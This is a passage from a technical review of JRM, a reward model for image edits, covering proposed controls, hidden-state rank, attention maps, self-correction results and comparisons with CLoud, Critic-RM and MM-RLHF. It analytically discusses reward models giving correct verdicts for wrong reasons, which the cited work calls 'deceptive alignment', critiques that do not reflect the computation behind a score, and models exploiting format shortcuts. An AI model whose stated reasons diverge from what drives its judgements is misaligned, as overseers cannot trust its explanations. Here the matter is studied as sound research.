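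### Separating facts from verdicts

Some experiments come closer to separating facts from evaluation. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained software agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a virtual room. Some agents also learned to predict text describing the properties of the object they were facing. Others learned to predict a written evaluation after each choice, which included the features that made the choice right or wrong. The researchers rewarded the agents only for their choice of object, and the agents needed no text when tested.

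In a two-dimensional room, agents could learn the task from either kind of text, and they learned faster with both. In a three-dimensional room, where an agent couldn't see all the objects at once, the factual text helped more. In a third task, agents had to experiment to discover whether colour, shape or texture counted. On its hard levels, only agents with evaluations learned anything. However, the evaluations in that task also named the feature that counted, so they supplied information as well as judgement. Each version with a single kind of text also had only two training runs.

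For JRM, this suggests that plain facts may help a lot when the instruction makes clear what to check, as when a user asks for blue grass. Visual quality is less well defined, so an evaluation might help the network learn which flaws matter to annotators.

Lampinen and colleagues also showed that text can influence learning without teaching any reasoning steps. They trained agents in rooms where the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any of the three earned the reward, but the explanations mentioned only one. In later tests, where a different object was unique in each feature, the agents chose by the feature from their explanations more than 85% of the time. Preference pairs are ambiguous in the same way, because an edit may have won for its blue grass or for its sharper dog. A caption that draws attention to the right objects could help resolve this ambiguity,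 which may be how captions provide half of JRM's gain.

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations, with and without explanations of the ratings. When they trained on a mixture of six datasets, explanations lowered the squared error for naturalness by about 31%, averaged over seven test sets. They then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from a dictionary gave little or no benefit, but words drawn at random from the pool of explanations improved the ratings, and drawing them only from explanations for the same rating improved them further.

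Neither kind of random text describes the conversation being rated, so part of the gain doesn't depend on relevant facts or reasoning. The real explanations still worked best. It isn't clear why random words helped here when shuffled critiques hurt JRM. It may be because random words contain few specific false claims, or because Shah and colleagues compared their models after a single epoch, which leaves little opportunity to memorise wrong pairings. Their training ratings came from language models, so the results mostly measure agreement with those models, although the error also fell on 500 human-rated conversations.

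### Controls that JRM still needs

The existing controls change several properties of the text at once. Better controls would start from the unscored critiques, which GPT-5 didn't have to fit to a score, and change one property at a time.

The most urgent experiment is to train on captions that match the critiques in length and detail. GPT-5 could write captions that describe every region the critique discusses, including the parts of the picture that stayed the same, with the same box coordinates. The choice of details needs as much care as the length, because in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026), captions about detailed visual patterns worked better for classifying textures, while the type of caption mattered little for flowers and pets. If matched captions brought JRM to about 84% on EditReward-Bench, the present gap between captions and critiques would reflect missing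 detail.

Another version of the text would give both sides of each comparison but leave out the conclusion. For edit B, it would state that the instruction asks for blue grass and that the grass in region 1 is green. Only the full critique would include the conclusion that the edit fails the second request, so any advantage of the full critique would come from that conclusion. The advantage should be largest where a verdict depends on several facts together. Researchers would therefore need to report results for simple and complex instructions separately, because an average over mostly simple edits could hide the effect.

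Researchers could also pair correct facts with false conclusions. For example, the text could correctly describe the green grass and then claim that the edit did everything the user asked. The conclusions should be wrong in a random half of the samples. If they were always wrong, the network could predict them by determining the correct verdict and reversing it, which would train the same features. If accuracy stayed close to that from training on ordinary unscored critiques, it would show that most of the benefit comes from the facts. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the false conclusions would also conflict with the preference labels.

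Scrambling the words within each critique would test whether the relations between words matter. *A Fistful of Words* (2021) describes a method from image captioning that randomizes word order and optionally removes common words. Each critique needs its own random order, because a fixed rule such as reversal would leave a grammar the model could learn. If scrambled critiques worked as well as intact ones, a critique would only need to name the right things in the right picture to help the reward model.

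Repeated training runs are just as necessary, because the differences to be detected are only one or two points. Training these four versions and the unscored critiques three times each would take 15 runs. At the reported time per run, that is 600 to 750 GPU-hours, or eight times as many if the reported time is for the whole machine.

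## Measurements inside the model

Varying the training text shows which texts improve JRM's scores, but not what changes in the backbone. To look for that change more directly, Yang and colleagues measured how widely the hidden states spread out, mapped the model's attention, and checked whether the language head's critiques agree with the reward head's scores.

### Effective rank and spectral entropy

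To measure the spread of a model's hidden states, researchers run the model on many edits and stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states and gives each one a singular value, which is large if the rows extend far in that direction. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the model uses only a small part of the space.

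Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, condensed the singular values into one number. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives its share, $p_k$, and

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, called the spectral entropy. Four equal singular values each have a share of 0.25, which gives an entropy of $\log 4$ and an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.168 and an effective rank of about 1.18. Ordinary rank counts every singular value above zero, so it is 4 in both cases.

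A common variant squares the singular values before computing the shares. This gives the largest direction much more weight and lowers the result for the second example from 1.18 to 1.003. The gap can be much larger in a real model. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured hidden states from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The result was 120.13 using the singular values but 1.06 using the variances, which correspond to the squares, because one direction held 99.5% of the variance. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which examines video and multimodal models, therefore reports the two versions separately.

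Yang and colleagues compared three versions of their reward model on the same batch of edited images.

| Text for the generation loss | Effective rank | Spectral entropy | Isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.86 | 3.8472 | 0.0897 |
| Captions | 78.67 | 4.1023 | 0.1223 |
| Critiques (JRM) | 91.77 | 4.5193 | 0.1199 |

The spectral entropies of 3.8472 and 4.5193 are the logarithms of the effective ranks, 46.86 and 91.77, so the two measures are the same measurement on different scales and can't count as separate evidence. The caption row doesn't fit this pattern. Its effective rank of 78.67 has a logarithm of 4.365, but its reported entropy is 4.1023, which would mean an effective rank of about 60.5. Perhaps one of the two figures is a misprint.

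The discrepancy matters because captions are the only intermediate case. They provide 71% of the increase from no text to critiques going by the effective rank, but 30% going by the entropy. Captions gave about half of JRM's gain in accuracy, which lies between these two figures, so the table doesn't show how closely rank follows accuracy even for these three models.

Isotropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over all directions. Yang and colleagues don't give a formula for it. The critique model is the most accurate of the three, but the caption model is slightly more isotropic.

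### A wider spread without reasoning

The generation loss should probably widen the spread of the hidden states regardless of what it teaches the model about judging. The ranking loss requires only two scores per edit, which the hidden states can encode in a few directions. Predicting a critique or a caption also requires information about objects, colours and positions. A network that recorded every object in detail would have a high effective rank even if it never compared any of them with the instruction.

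Comparisons, by contrast, need few dimensions. Whether the grass has the requested colour is a yes-or-no fact that a single direction can represent, so a network could get much better at such comparisons while its effective rank hardly changed. The increase in effective rank in JRM is thus compatible with hidden computation, but richer description explains it more simply, and training on captions, which contain no evaluation, also raised it.

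In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues say that joint training keeps the hidden states from collapsing. To establish that, they would need the effective rank of the original Qwen backbone, which they don't report. If it was already about 90, training on preferences alone lowered it and adding critiques only preserved it, much as GRM's generation loss is supposed to protect existing features. If the original rank was lower, training on critiques raised it.

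The measurements also leave out the most revealing case, the model trained on shuffled critiques, which was the least accurate. If its effective rank were also high, a high effective rank would be little evidence of a reward model's quality.

Wang found that training Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples raised its variance-based effective rank from 174.8 to 329.2, even though its loss on unseen text was 75% higher than after ordinary training. The version based on singular values rose too, and both results held for all three random seeds. A learning rate that was far too high also damaged the model, but whether effective rank rose or fell then depended on the version of the measure and on details such as whether the calculation first subtracted the average hidden state. Yang and colleagues don't mention whether they subtracted it.

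These results are for one small text model, and JRM's accuracy rose along with its rank, so they don't suggest that JRM is damaged. There is also good evidence that rank and accuracy are often correlated. In *RankMe* (2022), the singular-value version predicted how well image models trained without labels would do on later tasks, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites strong correlations in digital pathology. *Stable Rank as Intrinsic Reward Signal* (2025) uses a related measure, the total variance divided by the variance in the largest direction, to reward good responses.

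However, *RankMe* warns against comparing different training methods by rank, because rank isn't the only thing that affects performance. Training with a generation loss and training without one are arguably different methods. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also trained 108 small models and found that the effective rank of their output layers was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance.

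An example from *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) helps explain why the relationship varies. Suppose that hidden states have only two directions, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and that rescaling changes these to 1.2 and 0.8. No information is gained or lost, but the variance-based effective rank rises from 1.38 to 1.96. A linear readout with a fixed penalty on large weights finds strong directions easier to use. With a penalty of 1, the standard formula for such a readout gives these errors, as shares of the target's variance:

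| Target depends on | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker direction | 69% | 31% |
| The stronger direction | 13% | 21% |

The same increase in rank helps one target and hurts the other. For JRM, it matters whether the reward head uses the directions that critiques strengthened. Yang and colleagues could check this by keeping only the 47 strongest directions of JRM's hidden states and running the benchmarks again. If accuracy barely fell, the extra spread would explain little of the improvement in scores.

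### Maps of attention

The first version of the JRM paper also includes attention maps for the instruction to change a person's hair to yellow. JRM's attention concentrates on the hair, unlike that of a reward model trained without critiques. The later version omits the maps.

Better features would explain this pattern even if it appeared in many examples. Learning to predict box coordinates would probably be enough to make the network attend to the hair. The network must attend to the right region to judge the edit, but this attention doesn't show how it uses the information from that region.

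*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that attention maps have a more basic weakness. When the sequence is long enough relative to the dimension of the vectors that attention combines, different attention patterns can produce exactly the same output. For example, if two image patches of grass have identical vectors, moving attention from one to the other changes the map but nothing the network computes afterwards.

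Han and colleagues also show how to test whether a model uses attention patterns. They built a small reward model for mathematics that reads the hidden states and attention maps of the language model solving the problem. Shuffling the attention maps while leaving the hidden states alone cut its ranking accuracy from 78.55% to 62.54%. Part of this drop may come from an extra loss that trains the reward model to score perturbed attention below intact attention. A version trained without that loss had an accuracy of 76.43% with intact maps and 76.16% with shuffled ones, so it made almost no use of the maps.

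### Correcting edits with JRM's critiques

Yang and colleagues' last measurement involves both heads and uses images from GEdit-Bench, a benchmark for image editors. To build it, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025, *Step1X-Edit*) collected more than 1,000 editing requests from sites such as Reddit and removed similar ones, leaving 606 in 11 categories. They found public pictures that resembled the users' own photographs, or adapted the instruction where no such picture existed.

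GEdit-Bench rates the results with VIEScore, an automatic measure that Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *VIEScore*. A general-purpose model that accepts images, such as GPT-4o, writes its reasons and then gives several ratings from 0 to 10. Some of the ratings cover semantic consistency, meaning how well the image fits the request, and the others cover perceptual quality. If the first group is $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the second $b_1, b_2, \dots$, the overall score is

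$$O = \sqrt{\min(a_1, a_2, \dots) \times \min(b_1, b_2, \dots)}.$$

An edit rated 8 and 3 for consistency and 9 and 7 for quality gets $\sqrt{3 \times 7} \approx 4.6$, so one serious fault lowers the overall score.

VIEScore only roughly matches human judgment. With GPT-4o as the judge, Ku and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings over seven tasks, compared with 0.45 between human raters. Editing by text instruction was among its worst tasks. *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.43 on another set of edits with a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.53 for semantic consistency alone. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) argues that VIEScore can hide particular failures, giving the example of an editor that replaced a man instead of adding a woman to his left.

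For the self-correction test, Yang and colleagues selected edits with a low VIEScore from those the image editor OmniGen2 had made for GEdit-Bench. JRM's language head generated a critique of each one, and the editing model produced a revised edit with the critique as additional input. The reward head and VIEScore each scored the edits before and after revision.

VIEScore rose by an average of 0.44 for the 254 edits that started below 7, and by 2.39 for the 91 that started below 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that JRM's feedback helps at every level of difficulty. But the larger group includes the smaller one, so its gain could come entirely from the worst edits. If each figure is the mean for all edits below its threshold, subtraction gives the average change for each separate band of starting scores.

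| VIEScore before | Edits | Change in VIEScore | Change in JRM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 91 | +2.39 | +0.43 |
| 3 to 4 | 16 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| 4 to 5 | 62 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| 5 to 6 | 39 | −1.60 | +0.17 |
| 6 to 7 | 46 | −0.74 | +0.37 |

So the 163 edits that started between 3 and 7 lost about 0.65 points on average. Only the worst edits clearly improved.

Regression to the mean would produce this kind of convergence even if the critiques had no effect. OmniGen2 starts each edit from random noise, so a second attempt at the same request comes out differently, and the judge's ratings are also noisy. Edits with very low scores were partly unlucky and will tend to improve on a second attempt, while those that did well for a difficult request will tend to get worse. This explains the losses in the middle bands only if the requests are harder than average, because OmniGen2 averages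 6.4 on the whole benchmark. If they aren't, chance alone should have raised these scores too, so the revisions must have done some harm.

Yang and colleagues don't report results for the editor trying again without advice, with generic advice such as "improve the edit", or with a critique of a different picture. Without these controls, nobody can tell how much of the 2.39 points came from the content of the critiques.

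The reward head's scores are more favourable, but for the edits between 3 and 7 they rose by about 0.20 on average while VIEScore fell. On the scale of the ranking loss, a rise of 0.20 corresponds to only a 55% chance that an annotator prefers the revision. JRM's benchmark results suggest that it may be more accurate than VIEScore on these images, but it is less independent because the reward head shares a backbone with the language head that generated the edit requests. If the backbone wrongly represents a shadow as a flaw, the critique can include an instruction to remove it, and the reward head can then give the edited image a higher score.

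### Whether a critique explains the score

Yang and colleagues take the self-correction test as evidence that the two heads share a representation and that what the network learned from text affects the score. The heads share a backbone by design, and the comparisons with and without critiques already show that text affects the scores. Neither fact shows that a critique accurately explains why an edit got its score.

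Suppose the reward head gives edit B a low score because the dog looks blurred, and the language head generates a critique saying that the grass is still green. The critique describes the picture correctly but gives the wrong reason for the score. The critique can also be positive when the score is low. No term in JRM's total loss penalises this, and the reward head does not use the critique to compute the score. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), by contrast, the scoring head takes the model's critique as input, so a different critique can lead to a different score.

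The two heads also learn from different sources, the reward head from annotators' choices and the language head from GPT-5's explanations of those choices. When GPT-5 is wrong about why people disliked an edit, the training itself leads the heads to rely on different faults.

Studies of reward models that write their reasons before giving a verdict suggest that a correct verdict often comes with poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human explanations of preferences into separate points. They asked 19 language models for a verdict with five reasons and calculated the share of human points that the reasons covered, allowing each reason to match only one point.

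In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product named Tips. Human annotators preferred the second response, partly because the first omitted the product name and was too long. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also picked the second response. o3 gave three of the annotators' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the emoji and the heading, which described the texts as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. Over the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's reasons matched the annotators' almost 50% less often. Even the best models gave only around 40% of the annotators' reasons.

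Wang and colleagues also found that training a model only on whether its verdict is correct makes its reasons less like human ones. When they also rewarded the model for matching human reasons, the share of human points it covered rose from 25% to 37%. They call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model behaving well strategically. The models in their experiments didn't need a strategy, since a model can pick the better of two answers by luck or from a superficial cue.

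*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing preference judgements with mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter reward model gave flawed critiques for 44% of its correct preferences, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. A wrong derivation seldom produces the right number, but a guess between two responses is right half the time. JRM's ranking task also has only two possible outcomes per pair.

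A later measure in *EnGRICH* (2026) penalizes superfluous claims as well as missing ones. A critique that makes $a$ claims, $M$ of which match the $h$ points in the human explanation, scores $2M/(a+h)$. For example, a critique with five claims that match three of four human points gets 0.67. The researchers use this measure on pairs where the verdict is correct. The same could be done for JRM by collecting annotators' reasons for the pairs that its reward head ranks correctly.

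All of these measures compare a critique with human reasons, but a good match doesn't prove that the critique's reasons caused the verdict. Pan and colleagues object that every existing measure of faithfulness relies on a model's behaviour and that none directly verifies that the text reflects the computation. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tries to get closer to the computation by estimating which parts of the input influenced a model's answer and giving this information to the reward model that rates the explanation. This made misleading explanations less frequent in two controlled settings.

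The names of JRM's two scores may also be misleading. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines a reward model with 19 labelled outputs and finds that they form only about five independent groups. Safety, honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness scores rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86. JRM's scores for instruction following and visual quality may overlap in the same way, so a low instruction-following score could partly reflect a blurry image.

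### Tests of hidden computation

Better evidence would require only access to JRM's weights and a set of carefully chosen edits, with no retraining. A natural first step is to look for intermediate conclusions with probes, which are small classifiers that each predict one fact from the hidden states while the backbone stays fixed. For edit B, one probe could predict the colour of the grass, another the requested colour, and a third whether the two match.

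The third probe should be linear, meaning that it can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. If each colour can be blue or green, the right answer is "match" when the two colours are the same and "no match" when they differ. No weighted sum of two separate colour signals can distinguish these cases, so if a linear probe succeeds, the network has already combined the colours. Researchers should test the probe on colour pairs left out of its training data, because it could otherwise succeed by memorising particular combinations.

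If JRM performs a hidden computation, probes should detect the individual colours in earlier layers than they detect whether the colours match. The same probes should also be run on the model without text, the caption model and the original Qwen backbone. Preference training alone can teach a network to combine the colours, so only a difference between the models would show what the critiques contributed.

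A probe can find information that doesn't affect the score, so researchers also need to intervene on the hidden states. They could make a copy of edit B, changing only the grass to blue, and run both pictures through JRM. They would then run the original again, replacing the hidden states of the grass patches in one layer with those from the copy. If the score depends on whether the grass matches the instruction, this replacement should raise the score when the instruction asks for blue grass and lower it when the instruction asks for green. A network that scores blue grass higher regardless of the instruction would raise the score in both cases.

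Repeating this at different layers would show where the network stops relying on the grass patches. From that layer on, changing the match signal should change the score even if the colour signals stay the same. That would be the chain of intermediate results that the phrase "Latent Chain-of-Thought" implied. Such interventions are practical in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes removing unwanted features from a reward model's representations without retraining it.

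Researchers could test the critiques by changing the picture instead. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies this idea to text. It proposes a feature that supposedly drives a reward model's preference, has a language model add the feature to a response or remove it, and checks whether the reward moves in the predicted direction. The strictest criterion requires the reward to move as predicted both when the feature is added and when it is removed.

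For JRM, the predictions would come from its own critiques. If the critique of edit B lists the green grass as a fault, turning the grass blue should raise the instruction-following score and remove the complaint. Sharpening the dog, which the critique doesn't mention, should have little effect on either. If the complaint disappears but the score stays the same, the green grass had not lowered the score.

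## Comparisons with reward models that write their reasoning before scoring

If JRM's backbone has already learned what a critique would contribute, writing one before scoring should add little. Like JRM, Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), Critic-RM and MM-RLHF each train a language head on critiques and a reward head on preferences, but their reward heads compute the score only after the language head has written a critique.

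When a reward model that writes its reasoning before scoring beats an ordinary scalar model, part of the gain may come from training on critiques, which is the effect JRM relies on. The rest comes from writing at scoring time, which gives the network hundreds of extra forward passes and gives the reward head additional text as input. Only the gain from writing is evidence against the claim that JRM absorbs reasoning.

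### CLoud and the model's own critiques

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3 language models with 8 and 70 billion weights. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better response in each training pair. It also wrote a separate critique of every response, under instructions not to give a numerical score.

The researchers first train the language model on these critiques alone. The trained model then writes its own critique of every response, and these replace the originals. Only then do the researchers add a reward head and train the whole network on

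$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda L_{\text{LM}},$$

where the ranking loss compares two scores that each follow a critique. The best $\lambda$ was 1.25 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one. In JRM's notation, those are language weights of 0.56 and 0.43, provided that both methods normalise the generation loss in the same way.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat scalar models trained from the same Llama models by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. The advantage shrank when the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 responses. CLoud's picks had a higher win rate against a stronger model's answers than the scalar models' picks did, by 1.84 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 at 70 billion.

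A further experiment shows how much the reward head depends on the critiques used to train it. When Ankner and colleagues kept the 405B model's critiques throughout training, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model ended up about a point below the scalar model, even though it wrote a critique for every response. Its reward head was trained on critiques from the far stronger 405B model but scored responses using those of an 8B model.

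Deleting the critique from a finished CLoud model would not measure absorption, because the head was trained only on responses with critiques. Its accuracy would probably drop however much the backbone had learned.

### Critic-RM and another meaning of "latent"

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a method designed to work without a stronger teacher model. These researchers are a different group from the one that trained Llama-2 to give verdicts directly. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers discard a pair of responses if the average scores favour the one that annotators rejected. The same model then either summarises the remaining critiques or ranks them so that the researchers can keep the best two.

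They describe the critiques as "latent variables". In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but doesn't appear in it, and preference data indeed contain no critiques. If $z_c$ and $z_r$ are critiques of the chosen and rejected responses, the probability of the annotator's choice is a sum over all possible critiques:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{z_c, z_r} P(y_c \succ y_r \mid z_c, z_r, x)\; p^*(z_c \mid y_c, x)\; p^*(z_r \mid y_r, x).$$

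Here $p^*$ is the unknown distribution of ideal critiques. This sum is intractable, so the researchers replace it with a bound that splits into a ranking loss conditioned on the critiques and a loss for generating good critiques. In practice, the second loss becomes the ordinary generation loss on the filtered critiques.

The critiques that Critic-RM treats as latent variables are readable text that the model writes every time it scores. The "Latent Chain-of-Thought" in the first version of the JRM paper, by contrast, was supposed to be reasoning that never leaves the hidden states. Good results with Critic-RM's kind of latent variable are therefore not evidence that a network can reason without writing.

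Critic-RM's language weight stays at 1 for the first epoch, so the network learns only to write critiques, and then falls steadily to 0.1 over the second. The average is about 0.78, close to JRM's constant 0.7, but a constant weight worked worse for Critic-RM. The researchers use this schedule because, they say, reward models tend to overfit when trained on the preference pairs for more than one epoch, whereas the language head benefits from varied critiques of the same response.

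They also retrained several competing methods on the same backbone and preference pairs, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between published results. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench. SynRM takes its critiques from another model instead of writing them.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
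| SynRM | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM beats the scalar model by 3.2 or 4.1 points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 3.7% and 4.7%. CLoud's lead is only 1.2 points in this comparison, compared with 5.84 in its own paper at the same model size. A likely reason is that the scalar baseline is stronger here, at 86.4% rather than the roughly 77% in the CLoud paper, which leaves less room for critiques to improve accuracy.

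Safety, where the model often has to judge whether a response was right to refuse, accounts for at least 60% of Critic-RM's gain and nearly all of CLoud's. Reasoning may contribute less to these gains than it appears to. Critic-RM writes its critiques under task-specific instructions in both training and evaluation, and the safety instructions state when a good response should refuse and when it shouldn't. If the scalar model didn't get the same instructions, it scored lower partly because it lacked that information.

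Another test gives better evidence that writing critiques makes reward models rely less on shortcuts. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, with the final answer marked in a different format. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising the format. When Yu, Chen and colleagues gave the wrong solutions the same format as the correct ones, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the accuracy of the two versions of Critic-RM fell by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Critic-RM's smaller drop could come from its training or from the critique it writes for each solution, and this test can't distinguish between them. JRM could have the same advantage only if it comes from training.

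### Terse notes make poor critiques

For MM-RLHF, more than 50 annotators compared answers to questions about images and videos and wrote down their reasons. The reward model starts from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and its total loss is the ranking loss plus the generation loss. During training, the reward head always receives the reference critique instead of the model's own, an arrangement that lowered CLoud's performance by 3 to 6 points.

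The annotators' notes were accurate but short, and *MM-RLHF* reports that training directly on them brought no significant improvement. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o expand the notes into fuller critiques, with strict instructions not to speculate. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly. The version in the last row also learned from the expanded notes, but at scoring time it received a reference critique instead of writing its own.

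| Version | Multiple choice | Long answers | Short answers | Safety | Video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar only | 90 | 70 | 79 | 69 | 70 | 75 |
| Terse notes | 83 | 92 | 68 | 69 | 80 | 79 |
| Expanded notes | 93 | 100 | 71 | 66 | 92 | 85 |
| Reference critique supplied | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 92 | 93 |

The test has only 170 pairs, many of which share a question. The 4-point gain from terse notes amounts to about seven pairs and could easily be chance. The 10-point gain from expanded notes is more convincing.

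If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the expanded notes contain few new facts, so the fuller wording must have helped in some other way. Longer texts give the backbone more to learn from. A model trained on terse notes also writes terse critiques, which give its reward head less text to use when scoring. Only the effect on the backbone could benefit JRM, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

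The jump to 93% shows that the reward head relies heavily on the critique it is given. The figure also overstates what a perfect critic could achieve, because the annotators gave their reasons along with their rankings, so a reference critique largely reveals the ranking.

Bad critiques can also make a reward head that reads them less accurate. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), which introduced SynRM, varied the model that wrote the critiques. With a LLaMA-7B backbone, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4-Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat. This backbone makes an erratic reward model, since without critiques it ranked only 20% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly. With a 35-billion-parameter backbone, LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques raised reasoning accuracy from 71.8% to 73.9%. JRM avoids the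 risk of bad critiques when it scores, because its reward head reads no critique.

### Which judgements gain from writing

The theory of single forward passes predicts that writing out reasoning should help most when a judgement takes many steps, each depending on the last. The results by task fit this prediction only loosely. In Critic-RM, reasoning pairs gained 0.9 or 2.6 points, much less than safety pairs did. In MM-RLHF, results on safety didn't improve and results on short answers got worse.

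Solutions to mathematics problems already contain their working, though, so checking them may not take many steps. Checking solutions to problems that combine several skills might, and Critic-RM has a larger lead over the scalar model on some of those. On CrossEval, a set of realistic requests, the ranked version of Critic-RM beat the scalar model by 1.6 points on reasoning alone and 2.5 on coding alone, but by 11.0 on tasks that need both. However, the ranked version did no better than the scalar model on tasks that combine reasoning with tool use.

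Ankner and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. They had CLoud write up to 16 critiques of the same response and averaged the scores, which helped only on reasoning pairs, and by at most 0.70 points. They then grouped those pairs by the number of sentences in the solutions, as a rough measure of reasoning steps. Accuracy improved consistently only for solutions with one or two steps. For longer solutions, it declined beyond eight critiques.

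This doesn't refute the theory, because writing more critiques is different from writing a longer one. Sixteen short critiques of a solution don't build on one another, and if they all miss the same error, averaging them won't reveal it. RM-R1, a reward model from 2025, instead solves a mathematics or coding problem itself before comparing solutions to it. Solving the problem is the part of judging that is least likely to fit into one pass.

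### Direct and written verdicts

Mahan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train both GenRM, which gives its verdict immediately, and CoT-GenRM, which writes a chain of thought first. Comparing them shows how much written reasoning helps one language model before and after training. It doesn't show how scoring with a reward head differs from scoring with generated text, because neither version has a reward head.

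Before training, writing out its reasoning first raised the model's accuracy from 52.3% to 67.8% on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, and from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues then trained two versions on UltraFeedback, one that wrote its reasoning first and one that judged directly. Both reached about 74% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, but on RewardBench the version that wrote its reasoning reached 81.9% and the direct version 78.9%.

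The direct version trained only on verdict letters, never on critiques, which closed the whole gap on familiar data and about four-fifths of it on unfamiliar data. If JRM scored almost as well as a model that writes its reasoning, that alone wouldn't show that it had absorbed written reasoning, because ordinary training on verdicts can have the same effect.

Even the remaining 3 points may come mostly from voting. The written version takes a majority vote over 32 chains of thought, which Mahan and colleagues report added 3.8 points on RewardBench. With a single chain of thought, it would have scored about 78.1%, slightly below the direct version.

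Written reasoning made a much clearer difference in the models trained on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the model that judged directly scored 70.8% and the one that wrote its reasoning first scored 87.2%, a gap too large for voting to explain. An ordinary scalar model trained on the same data did worse than chance on these pairs, but on held-out pairs from UltraInteract it scored around 94%, compared with 90.2% for the model that wrote its reasoning. A model without written reasoning can evidently judge familiar problems very well and still fail on similar ones from another source. This is another reason to trust MMRB2 more than EditReward-Bench when evaluating JRM.

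The written version's accuracy also depended on how it learned to reason. The results above come from a training method that contrasts chains of thought that led to correct verdicts with ones that led to wrong verdicts. When the researchers applied the ordinary generation loss to the successful chains only, accuracy on UltraFeedback was 67.4%, no better than before training. They also trained the model on justifications that a model had written after seeing the correct verdict, much as GPT-5 wrote JRM's standard critiques. This worked well on familiar pairs, but the model did worse on RewardBench than before training.

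Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications differed too much from what the model would write by itself, so that on new tasks it reasoned in ways it hadn't trained on. CLoud's trouble with the 405B model's critiques has a similar explanation. This mismatch can hurt only a model whose score depends on text it writes, so scoring without writing may be safer when the best available critiques come from a much stronger model, as they do for JRM.

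UnifiedReward-Think, a 2025 reward model for images and video, comes closer to the comparison JRM needs because the same trained model can answer either directly or after written reasoning. Its developers predicted that learning to reason in writing would also improve direct answers. They report that it did, although answers given after written reasoning were still better. This is consistent with training providing part of the benefit and writing the rest. However, the training included reinforcement learning on preference data, and Mahan and colleagues' direct version shows that training on verdicts alone can produce a large improvement.

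### The price of a critique

How much a writing model may cost depends on how many scores a training run needs. Suppose that each update of an image editor requires scores for 288 images and that a critique has 300 tokens. A writing model then generates

$$288 \times 300 = 86{,}400$$

tokens per update. With four critiques per image, to average out unlucky ones, it generates 345,600. With 32, the number of samples in Mahan and colleagues' votes, it generates about 2.8 million. A scalar model generates none.

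A program can generate the critiques for many images in parallel, so with enough memory an update takes about 300 consecutive passes instead of 86,400. Both kinds of reward model also have to process the photograph, the edit and the instruction, which together may take up more tokens than the critique. Still, 300 consecutive passes take much longer than one, and the editor can't learn from an image until it has been scored. This delay matters most when the editor generates images quickly, since a few seconds of writing add little to several minutes of image generation.

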